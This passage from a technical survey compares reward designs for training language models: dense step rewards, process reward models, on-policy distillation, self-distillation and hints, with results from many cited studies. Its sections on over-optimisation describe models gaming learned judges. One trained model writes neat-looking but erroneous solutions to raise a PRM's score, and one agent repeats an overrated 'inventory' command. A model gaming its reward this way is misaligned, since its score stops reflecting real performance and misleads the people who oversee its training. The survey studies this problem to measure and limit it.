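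If the model in training never solves a problem, all its own continuations fail and every step gets zero credit. A prover that can finish from 5x = 6x − 14 but not from 5x = 6x − 7 still distinguishes the correct step from the incorrect one. The prover has to succeed more often after good steps than after bad ones, but it doesn't have to be stronger overall. If it can solve the problem from any starting point, its success rate never changes and every step gets zero reward.

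Setlur and colleagues reported that step rewards based on a prover's progress made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient as outcome rewards and raised accuracy by more than 6%. They trained a model to predict this progress, which moves most of the sampling to a stage before reinforcement learning. A fair comparison with plain GRPO would have to count that stage too. The experiments covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether the gains transfer to new kinds of task.

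### A dense reward that lowered the score

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained airline customer service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up flights or change bookings. It succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. They tested the agents on 50 new tasks of the same kind, with four attempts at each.

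The dense reward scored every turn. An action that exactly matched the reference solution earned 1, a partial match at least 0.5, a lookup 0.3, and any other change to the database 0.1. Errors and repeated actions cost 0.1 and 0.2. The results for the 30-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Updates | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0% |
| Outcome reward | 60 | 68.0% |
| Dense reward | 187 | 54.0% |
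| Outcome reward, plain GRPO | 480 | 54.0% |
| Recalibrated dense reward | not stated | 69.5% |

The 14-point advantage of outcome rewards over dense rewards is weaker evidence against density than it looks, because the runs differed in several other ways. The researchers attribute 70% of the gap to the learning rate, which was three times as high with the outcome reward. They attribute 25% to the way outcome rewards concentrated the update on decisive turns, and only 5% to step rewards that pushed in the wrong direction.

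These percentages are uncertain because the researchers inferred them from training curves and rollouts, not from runs that changed one factor at a time. Results on a 4-billion-parameter model don't support the learning-rate explanation well. With recalibrated rewards and a low learning rate, that model scored between 59.1% and 66.7%, and with a rate four times as high it scored 62.0%, though after fewer updates.

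Training length could also explain part of the gap. The successful run with the outcome reward stopped after 60 updates, and on the smaller model, performance with that reward fell sharply after 70. Plain GRPO, which also used an outcome reward, ran much longer and ended at 54.0%, the same as the dense reward.

Lookups were about equally common in successful and failed conversations, at 50.1% and 50.0%, so a reward of 0.3 for each carried almost no information about success. In failed conversations, the negative outcome term was far larger than this step reward, so the total reward discouraged lookups that the agent needed. The recalibrated reward gave nothing for lookups and penalised changes to the database that weren't in the reference solution.

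Recalibration brought the larger model to 69.5%, which Modecrua and colleagues present as a gain over the outcome reward. The 1.5-point difference is three conversations out of 200 and could easily be chance. A better reading is that careful reward design removed the damage.

The paper also reports that, after airline training, the smaller model scored 77.4% in retail and 32.0% in telecoms. It describes the retail result as strong transfer, but without the untrained model's scores in these domains, readers can't tell whether training raised or lowered performance.

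### Dense rewards for exploration

Dense rewards may be more useful for finding successful rollouts than for judging them. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) briefly trains a copy of the agent on a dense reward and uses the copy to collect new rollouts. It then replaces the dense rewards of these rollouts with the actual outcomes and mixes the most successful ones into the main agent's training data. About one-eighth of each training batch comes from the copy, and only outcomes determine the main agent's updates.

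The dense reward comes from a model that predicts a reward for each action, trained so that the predictions add up to the final outcome. Jia and colleagues' theory considers the same kind of reward. The tests were household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld) and shopping on a simulated website (WebShop). Success rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | Household tasks | Shopping |
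|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0% | 65.1% |
| GRPO with RSPO | 74.7% | 70.6% |
| PPO | 68.0% | 57.3% |
| PPO with RSPO | 76.6% | 69.3% |

RSPO improved every method that Liu and colleagues tried, though individual runs varied by several points. Another experiment suggests that the dense reward caused the improvement. When they trained the exploring copy on outcomes instead, the success rate on shopping tasks was 64.1%, no better than with plain GRPO.

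With GRPO, the copy's step rewards were added up into one score per attempt, so that version didn't use step-level credit. It probably worked because partial credit led the copy to make attempts that the main agent wouldn't have made, as in Clay and colleagues' experiments. The comparison counts only the main agent's updates, but the copy trains for just as many in each cycle, so at equal compute the advantage would be smaller and might disappear. Both benchmarks test familiar kinds of task, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained less than the smaller one in most comparisons.

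Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found a smaller benefit on MATH. They supplemented the usual correctness reward with graded scores from a language model that compared the rollouts, so failed rollouts received different scores. These scores, too, were for whole solutions. Qwen3-8B then reached a given accuracy with about 10% fewer updates, though this saving doesn't account for the compute used for the comparisons.

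Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) come closest to testing generalisation in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They built artificial reasoning problems in which a program can check every step, so the process reward doesn't depend on a fallible judge. They concluded that process-level rewards reduced reward hacking, meaning high reward without the intended behaviour, and made the reasoning more faithful. The tests include problems with more operations than in training and problems that use the same operations in unfamiliar stories. On the scale used here, these are harder or altered problems rather than new domains. Most real tasks also don't allow exact step checking.

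### When training exploits the judge

To be useful for choosing among a model's solutions, a PRM only needs to score accurately the kinds of solutions the model usually writes. Reinforcement learning changes what the model writes. Features that the PRM overrates become more common, so training gradually moves the model towards solutions that the PRM scores incorrectly. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

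In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with the product of a PRM's step scores as the only reward. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 14.2%, compared with 39.8% after GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. During training, the PRM's score rose quickly while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The model had learned to write long, neatly numbered solutions that looked careful but contained basic errors.

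Scores from a second PRM confirmed that the reasoning hadn't improved. On a set of hard problems, these solutions averaged 0.51 on the PRM used in training but 0.03 on the second. Solutions from a more cautious method scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both methods solved almost the same share of these problems, under 2%.

However, the same kind of training didn't always cause over-optimisation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 61.0% on MATH-500 after it, less than a point below GRPO. The severe case also used one score for each whole solution, so it is stronger evidence of the danger of trusting a PRM than of the danger of dense feedback.

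Agents can exploit a step judge in simpler ways. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a text-based cooking game in which a language model rated each action as helpful or unhelpful (*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*). The model rated the "inventory" command, which only lists what the agent is carrying, as helpful 81% of the time. After training, this command made up 24% of the agent's actions.

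A flawed dense reward can be wasteful and still work better than a very sparse one, as the results with this biased judge show. On new cooking environments, an 8-billion-parameter agent completed 25.6% of goals with the judge's rewards and 24.5% with only the game's own sparse rewards. Across three kinds of task, the average was 27.4% with the judge's rewards and 22.3% without them.

An unbiased step reward can also do harm. In a separate experiment by Singh and colleagues, the reward from sampled continuations, given a small weight, performed about as well as plain GRPO after the same number of updates. With a weight of 5, it lost 12.4 points. Accuracy fell from 25% to 12% even though the update stayed closely aligned with the direction that should raise it. The model's output became much more random, and its KL divergence from the original model was about 30 times as large as with small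 weights. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimisation.

DeepSeek's developers cited reward hacking when they explained why they hadn't used a PRM to train their reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
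- A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes additional resources and complicates the training process.

The paper acknowledges that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but concludes that their benefit is too small to justify the extra compute they need in large-scale reinforcement learning. The team based this judgement on its own experience with the approach, not on a published comparison. The evidence on over-optimisation supports the third reason. Singh and colleagues' results support the concern about compute only for sampled continuations, which take far more compute than running a PRM once on each rollout.

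### Limiting the influence of step scores

One remedy is to keep checking the judge against real outcomes. Yao and colleagues gave their agent an extra reward when its overall rating of an attempt agreed with the score from the environment. The share of goals completed rose from 25.6% to 28.9% in new cooking environments, and from 27.4% to 30.5% on average across all three kinds of task. The test environments were new, but they belonged to the same tasks as the training environments.

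When Liu and colleagues trained an agent on the dense reward alone, its success at shopping first rose and then fell, while the dense reward kept rising. RSPO addresses this problem by using no dense reward in the final updates.

VeriGate uses the PRM only when the outcome reward provides no information. If a group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts, VeriGate trains with ordinary GRPO. If every rollout fails, each token's score is the sum of the PRM's scores for its step and all later steps in the rollout. The method then subtracts the group's average from these sums and divides by their standard deviation, as GRPO does with outcome rewards.

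Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% and 12% for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. These are averages of relative gains, and a simple average of the six benchmark scores rises by only 3.0 and 1.6 points. Simple averages for the smaller model also make it possible to compare the parts of the method:

| Reward during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong, GRPO | 24.8 |
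| Right-or-wrong, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| One PRM score per solution, always | 10.0 |
| One PRM score per solution, only when all rollouts fail | 26.7 |
| Step scores, always | 21.7 |
| Step scores, only when all rollouts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups accounts for most of the improvement over using it everywhere. With that restriction, using step scores instead of a single score per solution adds only 1.1 points. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, comes within 1.2 points of VeriGate. More than two-thirds of VeriGate's gain over GRPO comes from one small competition benchmark. All six benchmarks are mathematical, so the study can't show whether the gains extend to other subjects.

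VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, and this method has its own weakness. If the PRM gives the faulty attempt's steps 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90, the sums are 2.90, 1.95, 1.00 and 0.90, so the slip receives more credit than the valid deduction after it. Longer solutions also collect larger sums. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a model can't gain by raising all the sums in a group by the same amount or the same factor, but the proof doesn't rule out gains from making some solutions longer than others.

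The restriction also means that the PRM is used only on problems where every rollout failed. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores agreed reasonably well with correctness on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems. VeriGate therefore relies on PRM scores for the problems where the model most needs help, even though the scores are least reliable there.

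## Teachers that grade every token

On-policy distillation is the densest form of feedback in common use, because a teacher model scores every token the student writes. Students usually improve on new problems when the teacher is a separate, stronger model, and they often improve as much when training ignores most of the scores. Results are worse for self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student with a solution or other help in its prompt. Both methods grade every token, so density alone can't explain the difference.

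### From the teacher's probabilities to an update

In its usual form, on-policy distillation repeats four steps:

1. The student samples a rollout.
2. The teacher reads the rollout and computes, at each position, the probability it would have given the student's token.
3. The trainer subtracts the log of the student's probability from the log of the teacher's. The result is the token's reward.
4. The update makes tokens with positive rewards more probable and tokens with negative rewards less probable.

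If cₜ stands for the problem and all tokens before position t, the reward and the loss for a rollout of T tokens are

rₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | cₜ) − log π(yₜ | cₜ)

loss = − (1/T) Σₜ rₜ log π(yₜ | cₜ)

where training treats rₜ as a constant.

In the fraction problem, after "5x = 6x −", the student gave "7" a probability of 0.8 and "14" a probability of 0.2, while the teacher gave them 0.1 and 0.9. The reward is log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08 for writing "7" and log(0.9/0.2) = +1.50 for writing "14". Since the student writes "7" four times out of five, the average reward is −1.36. This is the KL divergence calculated earlier with its sign reversed, so raising the average reward brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The trainer could also compare the models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, but Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) note in *DIAL-OPD* that this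 takes a great deal of bandwidth and storage, and most developers use only the tokens the student sampled.

Unlike the step credits described earlier, these rewards don't depend on the final answer. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token's reward measures the teacher's preference, not the token's contribution to a correct solution. A student that fully minimised this loss would copy the teacher exactly, including its mistakes.

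Liu and colleagues inspected the token that the teacher penalised most in each rollout during the first 20 updates of one run. Most of these tokens were correct words, digits or symbols that the teacher would have written differently, and only a small share were mathematical errors. The fraction problem, where the largest penalty falls on the mistake, is therefore a favourable example.

Adhinarta and colleagues list two uses of on-policy distillation. Qwen's developers used it to train small models from larger ones. In 2026, Kimi's developers and others reported using it to merge several specialist models into one. Each specialist can grade the student's rollouts in its own domain, so the student doesn't have to transfer what it learns from one domain to another.

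### Grading fewer tokens

If the density of supervision causes the benefits or harms of on-policy distillation, using fewer of the teacher's scores should change the results. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. The student always wrote complete solutions, but they varied the share of tokens, chosen at random, that the loss covered. After the same number of updates, the student scored 30.2% on MATH-500 when trained on all tokens and 38.4% when trained on 80% of them. Every share from 40% to 90% did better than all tokens.

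Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small model can't absorb so many noisy signals. When they used a 4-billion-parameter student instead, it scored 71.2% with all tokens, 72.6% with 30% of them and 70.6% with 10%. On 500 problems, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Their own larger evaluation casts doubt on the benefit of random selection. These are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

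| Teacher and student | All tokens | Random 40% | Selected 40% | All tokens, limited rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B and 0.6B | 19.4 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 23.8 |
| 4B and 1.7B | 32.1 | 27.5 | 35.4 | 34.1 |
| 8B and 0.6B | 20.0 | 19.1 | 24.6 | 23.7 |
| 8B and 1.7B | 32.9 | 31.3 | 34.6 | 33.5 |

For every pair, using a random 40% of tokens did worse than using all of them. Even on MATH-500, the first pair scored 33.7% with a random 40% and 35.9% with all tokens, the reverse of the earlier ranking at that share. Random selection therefore doesn't reliably help.

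The fourth column shows DIAL-OPD, which selects tokens by how much the two models disagree. The version in the table ranks tokens by the difference between the two models' probabilities. The reward, which is the log ratio of those probabilities, is a poor guide to disagreement because it can be large even when both models give a token a very low probability. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is log 10, or 2.3, and the difference is 0.72. If the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.001, the reward is the same, but the difference is only 0.0009.

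Very unlikely tokens can distort training. Zhao and colleagues kept the 10% of tokens with the largest rewards, positive or negative. Tokens that both models gave a probability of 1% or less made up a fifth of this selection but half of the total reward. Replacing them with other tokens raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 25.6% to 38.4%.

The last column shows PowerOPD, an earlier method that trains on every token but limits extreme rewards. It achieves 35% to 83% of DIAL-OPD's gain over ordinary distillation, depending on the pair. Correcting unreliable rewards can therefore produce much of the improvement without making the feedback sparser.

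Liu and colleagues went much further and trained on only one or two tokens in each rollout of several thousand. They tested nine pairs of teacher and student from the Qwen3 family. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems was as follows for three of the pairs:

| Tokens in the loss | 1.7B student, 30B teacher | 4B student, 4B teacher | 8B student, 4B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
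| All | 27.5% | 16.1% | 47.5% |
| One at random | 15.6% | 10.8% | 29.9% |
| The one with the highest reward | 29.0% | 16.4% | 48.1% |
| The one with the lowest reward | 26.8% | 14.3% | 42.8% |
| The highest and the lowest | 28.9% | 15.4% | 49.3% |

Training on one random token per rollout gave 37% to 47% of the gain from training on all tokens, and training on only the token with the highest reward matched the full gain. Liu and colleagues report that the best sparse variant beat training on all tokens in seven of the nine pairs and matched it in the other two. This comparison favours sparse training because it picks the best of six variants after testing them. Leads of one or two points on 90 competition problems are also weak evidence. Still, the results show that most of the teacher's scores are unnecessary for these gains.

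The best variants train the student on only a few tokens, but the teacher first has to grade the whole rollout to find where the reward is highest. Training on fewer tokens saves memory, though the student still has to generate every rollout, which takes most of the compute.

The students also didn't have to imitate the teacher closely to score well. With the 8B student, training on all tokens reduced the KL divergence from the teacher from 0.268 to 0.184. Training on the highest-reward token raised it to 1.116, yet this student scored 48.1%, slightly above the teacher's 46.8%.

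Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, offer an explanation for why so many scores are unnecessary. They sampled 64 rollouts for a single problem and kept them fixed throughout training. Grading only the first 1,024 tokens of each rollout gave almost the same accuracy on new competition problems as grading up to 7,168. Grading just one stretch of 1,024 tokens, whether early or late, shrank the gap between student and teacher by about 92% in that stretch and by 47% to 70% in ungraded stretches. This suggests that the student learns largely the same thing from scores in different parts of a solution.

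Yao and colleagues use this overlap to save compute. Their method cuts off all rollouts in a batch at a random, usually short, length. In mathematics, it reached slightly higher accuracy than ordinary on-policy distillation with about 45% of the compute per update.

Students trained on all tokens improved substantially on new problems, so none of these experiments suggests that grading every token harms near transfer. The experiments don't test far transfer, because each student was trained and tested in the same field, either mathematics or programming. Most of the models also belong to the Qwen family. When Liu and colleagues tried Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Mistral 3, on-policy distillation didn't improve the students even with all tokens. It did work with a Llama student and teacher, but only some of the sparse variants matched training on all tokens.

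### A copy of the student as the teacher

If z stands for the extra text in the teacher's prompt, the self-distillation loss is

loss = Σₜ D( π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), π(· | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

D is a distance measure such as the KL divergence, and training changes only the first distribution. Suppose z is the reference solution to the fraction problem. After the student writes "5x = 6x −", the teacher can copy the "14" from its prompt and may give that token a probability of 0.9, even though the same model without the solution gives it 0.2.

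Hübotter and colleagues introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In SDPO, the extra text is a successful rollout for the same problem, along with any available feedback, such as error messages from failed tests. They reported 7.6% higher accuracy with SDPO than with GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems. SDPO also did better than GRPO on science questions and tool use, with much shorter answers.

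*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which the extra text is a reference solution. The paper reported gains on three sets of competition problems for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. OPSD needed 100 updates, while the GRPO runs it was compared with lasted 500.

Both methods assume that the extra text turns the model into a good teacher. In the ideal case, the teacher's probability for a solution y would be proportional to

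π(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where R is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and β controls the size of the change. If the student solves a problem one time in four and β is 1, this teacher gives each correct solution about 2.7 times as much weight, which raises its success rate to 48%. The correct solutions keep their proportions relative to one another. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that a small step towards such a teacher changes the student in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the outcome.

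A real model with a solution in its prompt may behave quite differently. It may favour the approach in that solution over other correct ones, or write as though the answer were already certain.

### Fewer expressions of doubt

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how help in the prompt changes a model's writing. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, 100 mathematics problems that it solved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts, and counted its uses of ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

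| Help in the prompt | Correct | Average length in tokens | Doubt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Response written with a full solution in the prompt | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its exploratory reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The responses had fewer doubt words partly because they were shorter, but the rate also fell, from 14 per thousand tokens without help to 5 with the full solution.

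Such words can help a model that doesn't have the solution. In the fraction problem, a student that reaches x = 7 might write "Wait, 7/14 is 1/2, not 2/5" and go back to find the mistake. A teacher with the solution in its prompt has little need for this check, so it tends to give "Wait" a low probability. The student then learns to check less, even though it will still make mistakes at test time and won't have the solution.

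Kim and colleagues tested the effect on accuracy by fine-tuning the same model on 800 of its own correct responses. The model had written the responses without help in one version and with full solutions in the prompt in the other. Its AIME24 score was 54.8% before training, 51.0% after SFT on the unguided responses and 20.2% after SFT on the guided ones. On the easier MATH-500, it scored 92.2% before training, 90.9% with unguided responses and 65.5% with guided ones.

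Both training sets came from the same model, contained only correct solutions and had a target at every token, so neither density nor a different author can explain the gap. But the unguided responses were about six times as long, so this experiment can't separate the effect of losing doubt words from the effect of losing everything else in a long solution, such as alternative approaches and intermediate calculations.

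Self-distillation on the student's own rollouts had a similar effect. Training on about 14,000 mathematics problems with GRPO raised the model's AIME24 score from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with full solutions in the teacher's prompt reduced the score by about 40%. With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, SDPO with only the final write-up performed about as well as GRPO on the training problems, but it got steadily worse on AIME24 as training continued.

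To test whether losing doubt words itself causes harm, Kim and colleagues penalised these words during GRPO. They capped the advantage of each of the ten words at −0.5, even in correct rollouts. In a group where one rollout in four was correct, an ordinary token in the correct rollout would get +1.73 and "wait" would get −0.5. Training then produced shorter responses and lower accuracy, as SDPO had.

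This is better evidence of causation, though the decline was milder than with SDPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that models can express doubt in ways the list doesn't cover. SDPO may also change the reasoning in other harmful ways. Penalising equally common neutral words would show how much of the decline comes from the penalty disrupting the text in general.

The number of training problems may explain why Hübotter and colleagues got such good results. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On new problems, SDPO lowered the model's score most when there were few training problems, and even with the full dataset the model scored lower than before training.

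The tests in the original SDPO evaluation were closer to the training data. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types. The programming set has only 131 problems, which are used for both training and testing. Shorter, more confident answers work well when the same kinds of problem recur.

### New code, new subjects and longer training

SDPO also failed on new programming problems with models other than Qwen3-8B. When Adhinarta and colleagues ran the same test with Qwen3-14B, SDPO lowered its score by 0.5 points, while GRPO raised it by 4.9. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, SDPO lowered the score by 9.9 points and GRPO raised it by 2.6. Qwen3-14B also wrote fewer different programs for each training problem after SDPO than after GRPO, which is consistent with memorising particular solutions.

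SDPO's lead on the training problems depended on when training stopped. The original comparison covered about 80 updates, when Adhinarta and colleagues also found SDPO ahead. On both Qwen models, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 updates. After 200 updates, Qwen3-8B scored 50.9% on the training problems with GRPO and 48.9% with SDPO. On Olmo, SDPO stayed ahead on the training problems despite its large loss on new ones.

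They also trained Qwen3-8B on one of five subjects at a time and tested it on all five. The table gives accuracy on new questions in the trained subject and the average change, in points, across the other four:

| Trained subject | Before | SDPO | SDPO, other subjects | GRPO | GRPO, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5% | 52.5% | −12.8 | 51.0% | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3% | 77.7% | −16.6 | 68.9% | +1.6 |
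| Materials science | 59.0% | 73.5% | −7.1 | 76.2% | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2% | 73.1% | −12.5 | 72.4% | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9% | 53.5% | +0.9 | 66.3% | −2.1 |

SDPO learned faster early on in biology, chemistry and physics, but its only clear advantage in a trained subject was in chemistry. After training on any of the four sciences, it did worse elsewhere. Some losses were extreme. For example, training on physics reduced tool-use accuracy from 57.9% to an average of 12.5%, with large differences between runs. Tool calls have to follow a fixed format, so part of this drop may come from malformed calls.

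Tool use seems to be an exception, because SDPO's average in the other subjects rose by 0.9 points and GRPO's fell. But that rise is smaller than the variation between runs, and SDPO ended below its starting level in tool use itself. The result is better evidence that SDPO failed to learn the task than that it transfers well.

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's first update with the direction that would raise the reward on new problems. On the programming problems, the cosine for Qwen3-8B was +0.12 with GRPO and −0.17 with SDPO. For the other two models, SDPO's cosine was slightly positive but lower than GRPO's. These cosines agree with the results on new problems, but the measure applies only to very small updates. In mathematics, OPSD updates on Qwen3-8B pointed away from higher reward even in versions that later improved accuracy considerably.

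### What OPSD teaches

In OPSD, the recipe described earlier, the student's gain came from the teacher's thinking mode and not from the reference solution. After training with a thinking teacher, the Qwen3 students wrote responses 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before, even with thinking mode off. Up to 70% of the responses contained a stray marker that normally closes a block of thinking. OPSD had taught the students to think at length in a mode meant for direct answers. SFT on the solutions in the training set taught them this more effectively, averaging 50.0% on the three competition sets, compared with 44.6% for the best version of OPSD.

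The original paper tested its students in thinking mode, where there was much less to gain. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.1% before training and 65.0% after OPSD. It reached 65.3% when the teacher had no solution in its prompt and 65.1% when the solution belonged to a different problem. Across all models and test modes, the correct reference solution gave the best average in only three of eighteen comparisons, each time by less than one percentage point.

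### Remedies and replies

One remedy is to give the teacher a weaker hint. When Kim and colleagues removed the exploratory reasoning from the solution in the teacher's prompt and kept only the final write-up, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost less accuracy on new problems, though it still ended below its starting level. A weaker hint also leaves the teacher with less to teach, so this remedy gives up some of self-distillation's intended advantage.

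Another precaution is to keep the teacher fixed. SDPO normally updates the teacher slowly to follow the student. If the student becomes more confident, so does the teacher, which then pushes the student further in the same direction. Kim and colleagues found that even slow updates shortened responses and lowered accuracy more than a fixed teacher did. Their main experiments used a fixed teacher, so the losses reported above occurred despite this precaution.

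A third approach restricts what the teacher controls. Pan and colleagues (2026) keep GRPO and use the teacher only to adjust how much credit each token receives, so the outcome still affects the update. Training on fewer tokens may also help. In one of Adhinarta and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, applying the loss to only the last 10% of tokens was enough to produce OPSD's small gains in thinking mode. That experiment doesn't show whether masking the other tokens would prevent the losses that SDPO causes on new problems.

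Supporters of self-distillation can reply that the negative results cover only some of its uses. Adhinarta and colleagues studied two recipes on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and earlier work suggests that self-distillation improves with model size. The study didn't test newer recipes or tasks whose answers a program can't check, where GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward isn't available. When a developer needs a model for a few recurring tasks, faster learning and shorter answers may be worth somewhat worse performance on other tasks.

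### Density or privileged information?

The evidence suggests that the text in the teacher's prompt is the main cause of harm. Kim and colleagues' two sets of SFT responses had equally dense targets, but only the solution-guided set caused a large drop in performance. In OPSD with a thinking teacher, removing the reference solution from the prompt left the density unchanged and improved the student's results with thinking mode off. Zhao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues instead kept the teacher the same and varied the number of graded tokens, and their students improved on new problems even when every token was graded.

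The harm may not come from the information in the solution. When Adhinarta and colleagues gave the thinking teacher the solution to a different problem, the student averaged 33.2% without thinking mode, almost the same as with the right solution. Individual runs varied widely, but the result suggests that any finished solution in the prompt can make the teacher write in a less exploratory style. Kim and colleagues found a larger effect with more helpful text, so the content may matter in their setting. In both cases, the student learns from a teacher whose writing depends on text that the student won't have.

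Dense supervision may still make this problem worse. An outcome reward can reinforce "wait" when it appears in a successful rollout. A teacher biased against the word penalises it in successful and failed rollouts alike, so the same bias enters every update. Adhinarta and colleagues found that self-distillation updates were nearly identical across repeated runs, with a noise measure of at most 0.05, compared with 2 to 4 for GRPO. This consistency helps when the teacher is right, but a biased teacher's errors don't average out. Running SDPO with the same prompts and only a few graded tokens per rollout would show how much density worsens the problem.

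## Hints and partial solutions, and their withdrawal

Hints put privileged information in the student's own prompt, whereas self-distillation gives it to the teacher. The student still writes the rest of the solution and receives a single reward for it. In mathematics, the best hint methods beat plain GRPO by about one to three points on tests without hints, but they usually take longer to train. Hints also seem to work better when they are reduced as the model improves, although only a few experiments have tested this.

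### Help during practice and later performance in people

Help can improve human learners' practice without improving what they can do later. In *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning*, Winstein and Schmidt (1990) had people practise moving a lever in a set pattern. One group saw its error after every attempt, and the other after half of the attempts on average, often at first and rarely towards the end. The groups did about equally well in practice, but the group with less feedback was more accurate a day later, when neither group got feedback.

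Other results favour more guidance. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, Sweller and Cooper (1985) compared students who studied worked examples with students who solved the problems themselves. The students who studied examples needed much less practice time and later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. The advantage was limited to problems with the same structure as the examples.

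Worked examples help beginners most. As learners gain knowledge, the same guidance can stop helping or even hinder them, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Teachers and tutoring software therefore often gradually reduce their help, for example by leaving the student more steps to complete in each new example.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). Access to an ordinary chatbot raised scores on mathematics practice problems by 48%, and a version that gave teacher-designed hints raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. The hints largely prevented this loss but didn't produce a clear gain.

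Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, tested an AI tutor that adjusts its help. Each of 131 adults worked on three Python tasks, with a different tutor for each task. One tutor answered any request and another only asked questions. The adaptive tutor gave more help whenever the learner failed to use the last hint, and returned to the lightest help once the learner made progress. It revealed the full answer in one session in sixteen, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor, and it frustrated learners less. The study compared only what happened during the tasks, so it shows that withdrawing help this way is practical, but not that people learn more from it.

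These studies offer only an analogy for language models. People can hand work over to an AI assistant, and Hou, Lee and colleagues cite evidence that people plan and monitor less when they do. A model in GRPO can't skip the rest of the solution, and training changes its parameters directly according to the reward. Still, the analogy suggests measuring the performance of both people and models after the help is removed.

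### How a hint restores the training signal

GRPO gets no signal from a problem when every rollout in the group fails, so a hint helps by making some of them succeed. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem 0.5% of the time. Hints of increasing strength might have these effects in groups of eight:

| Prompt | Success rate | Groups with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.5% | 4% |
| Weak hint | 10% | 57% |
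| Moderate hint | 50% | 99% |
| Nearly complete solution | 98% | 15% |

The best hint for this purpose brings the success rate close to 50%. With a much stronger hint, every rollout succeeds in most groups, and the signal disappears again. *ADHint* (2025) found a similar optimum in practice. Its hints reveal the beginning of a solution, and accuracy peaked when they revealed 20% of it, which kept average rewards between 0.5 and 0.7.

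A hint restores the training signal for the prompt that contains it, but the model is tested without the hint. When GRPO samples rollouts with a hint, the update normally raises the probability of correct solutions given both the problem and the hint. Any gain on the problem alone is indirect and comes from using the same parameters for both prompts.

A trainer could instead sample with the hint and remove it from the prompt when computing the update. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, SAGE, the model turns a reference solution into a short plan, which serves as the hint. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 4,500 problems for which an earlier run had never produced a correct rollout. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 59.2% when the hint stayed in the prompt for the update and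 56.5% when it was removed. Removing the hint makes the rollouts off-policy, because the model would seldom have written them from the problem alone.

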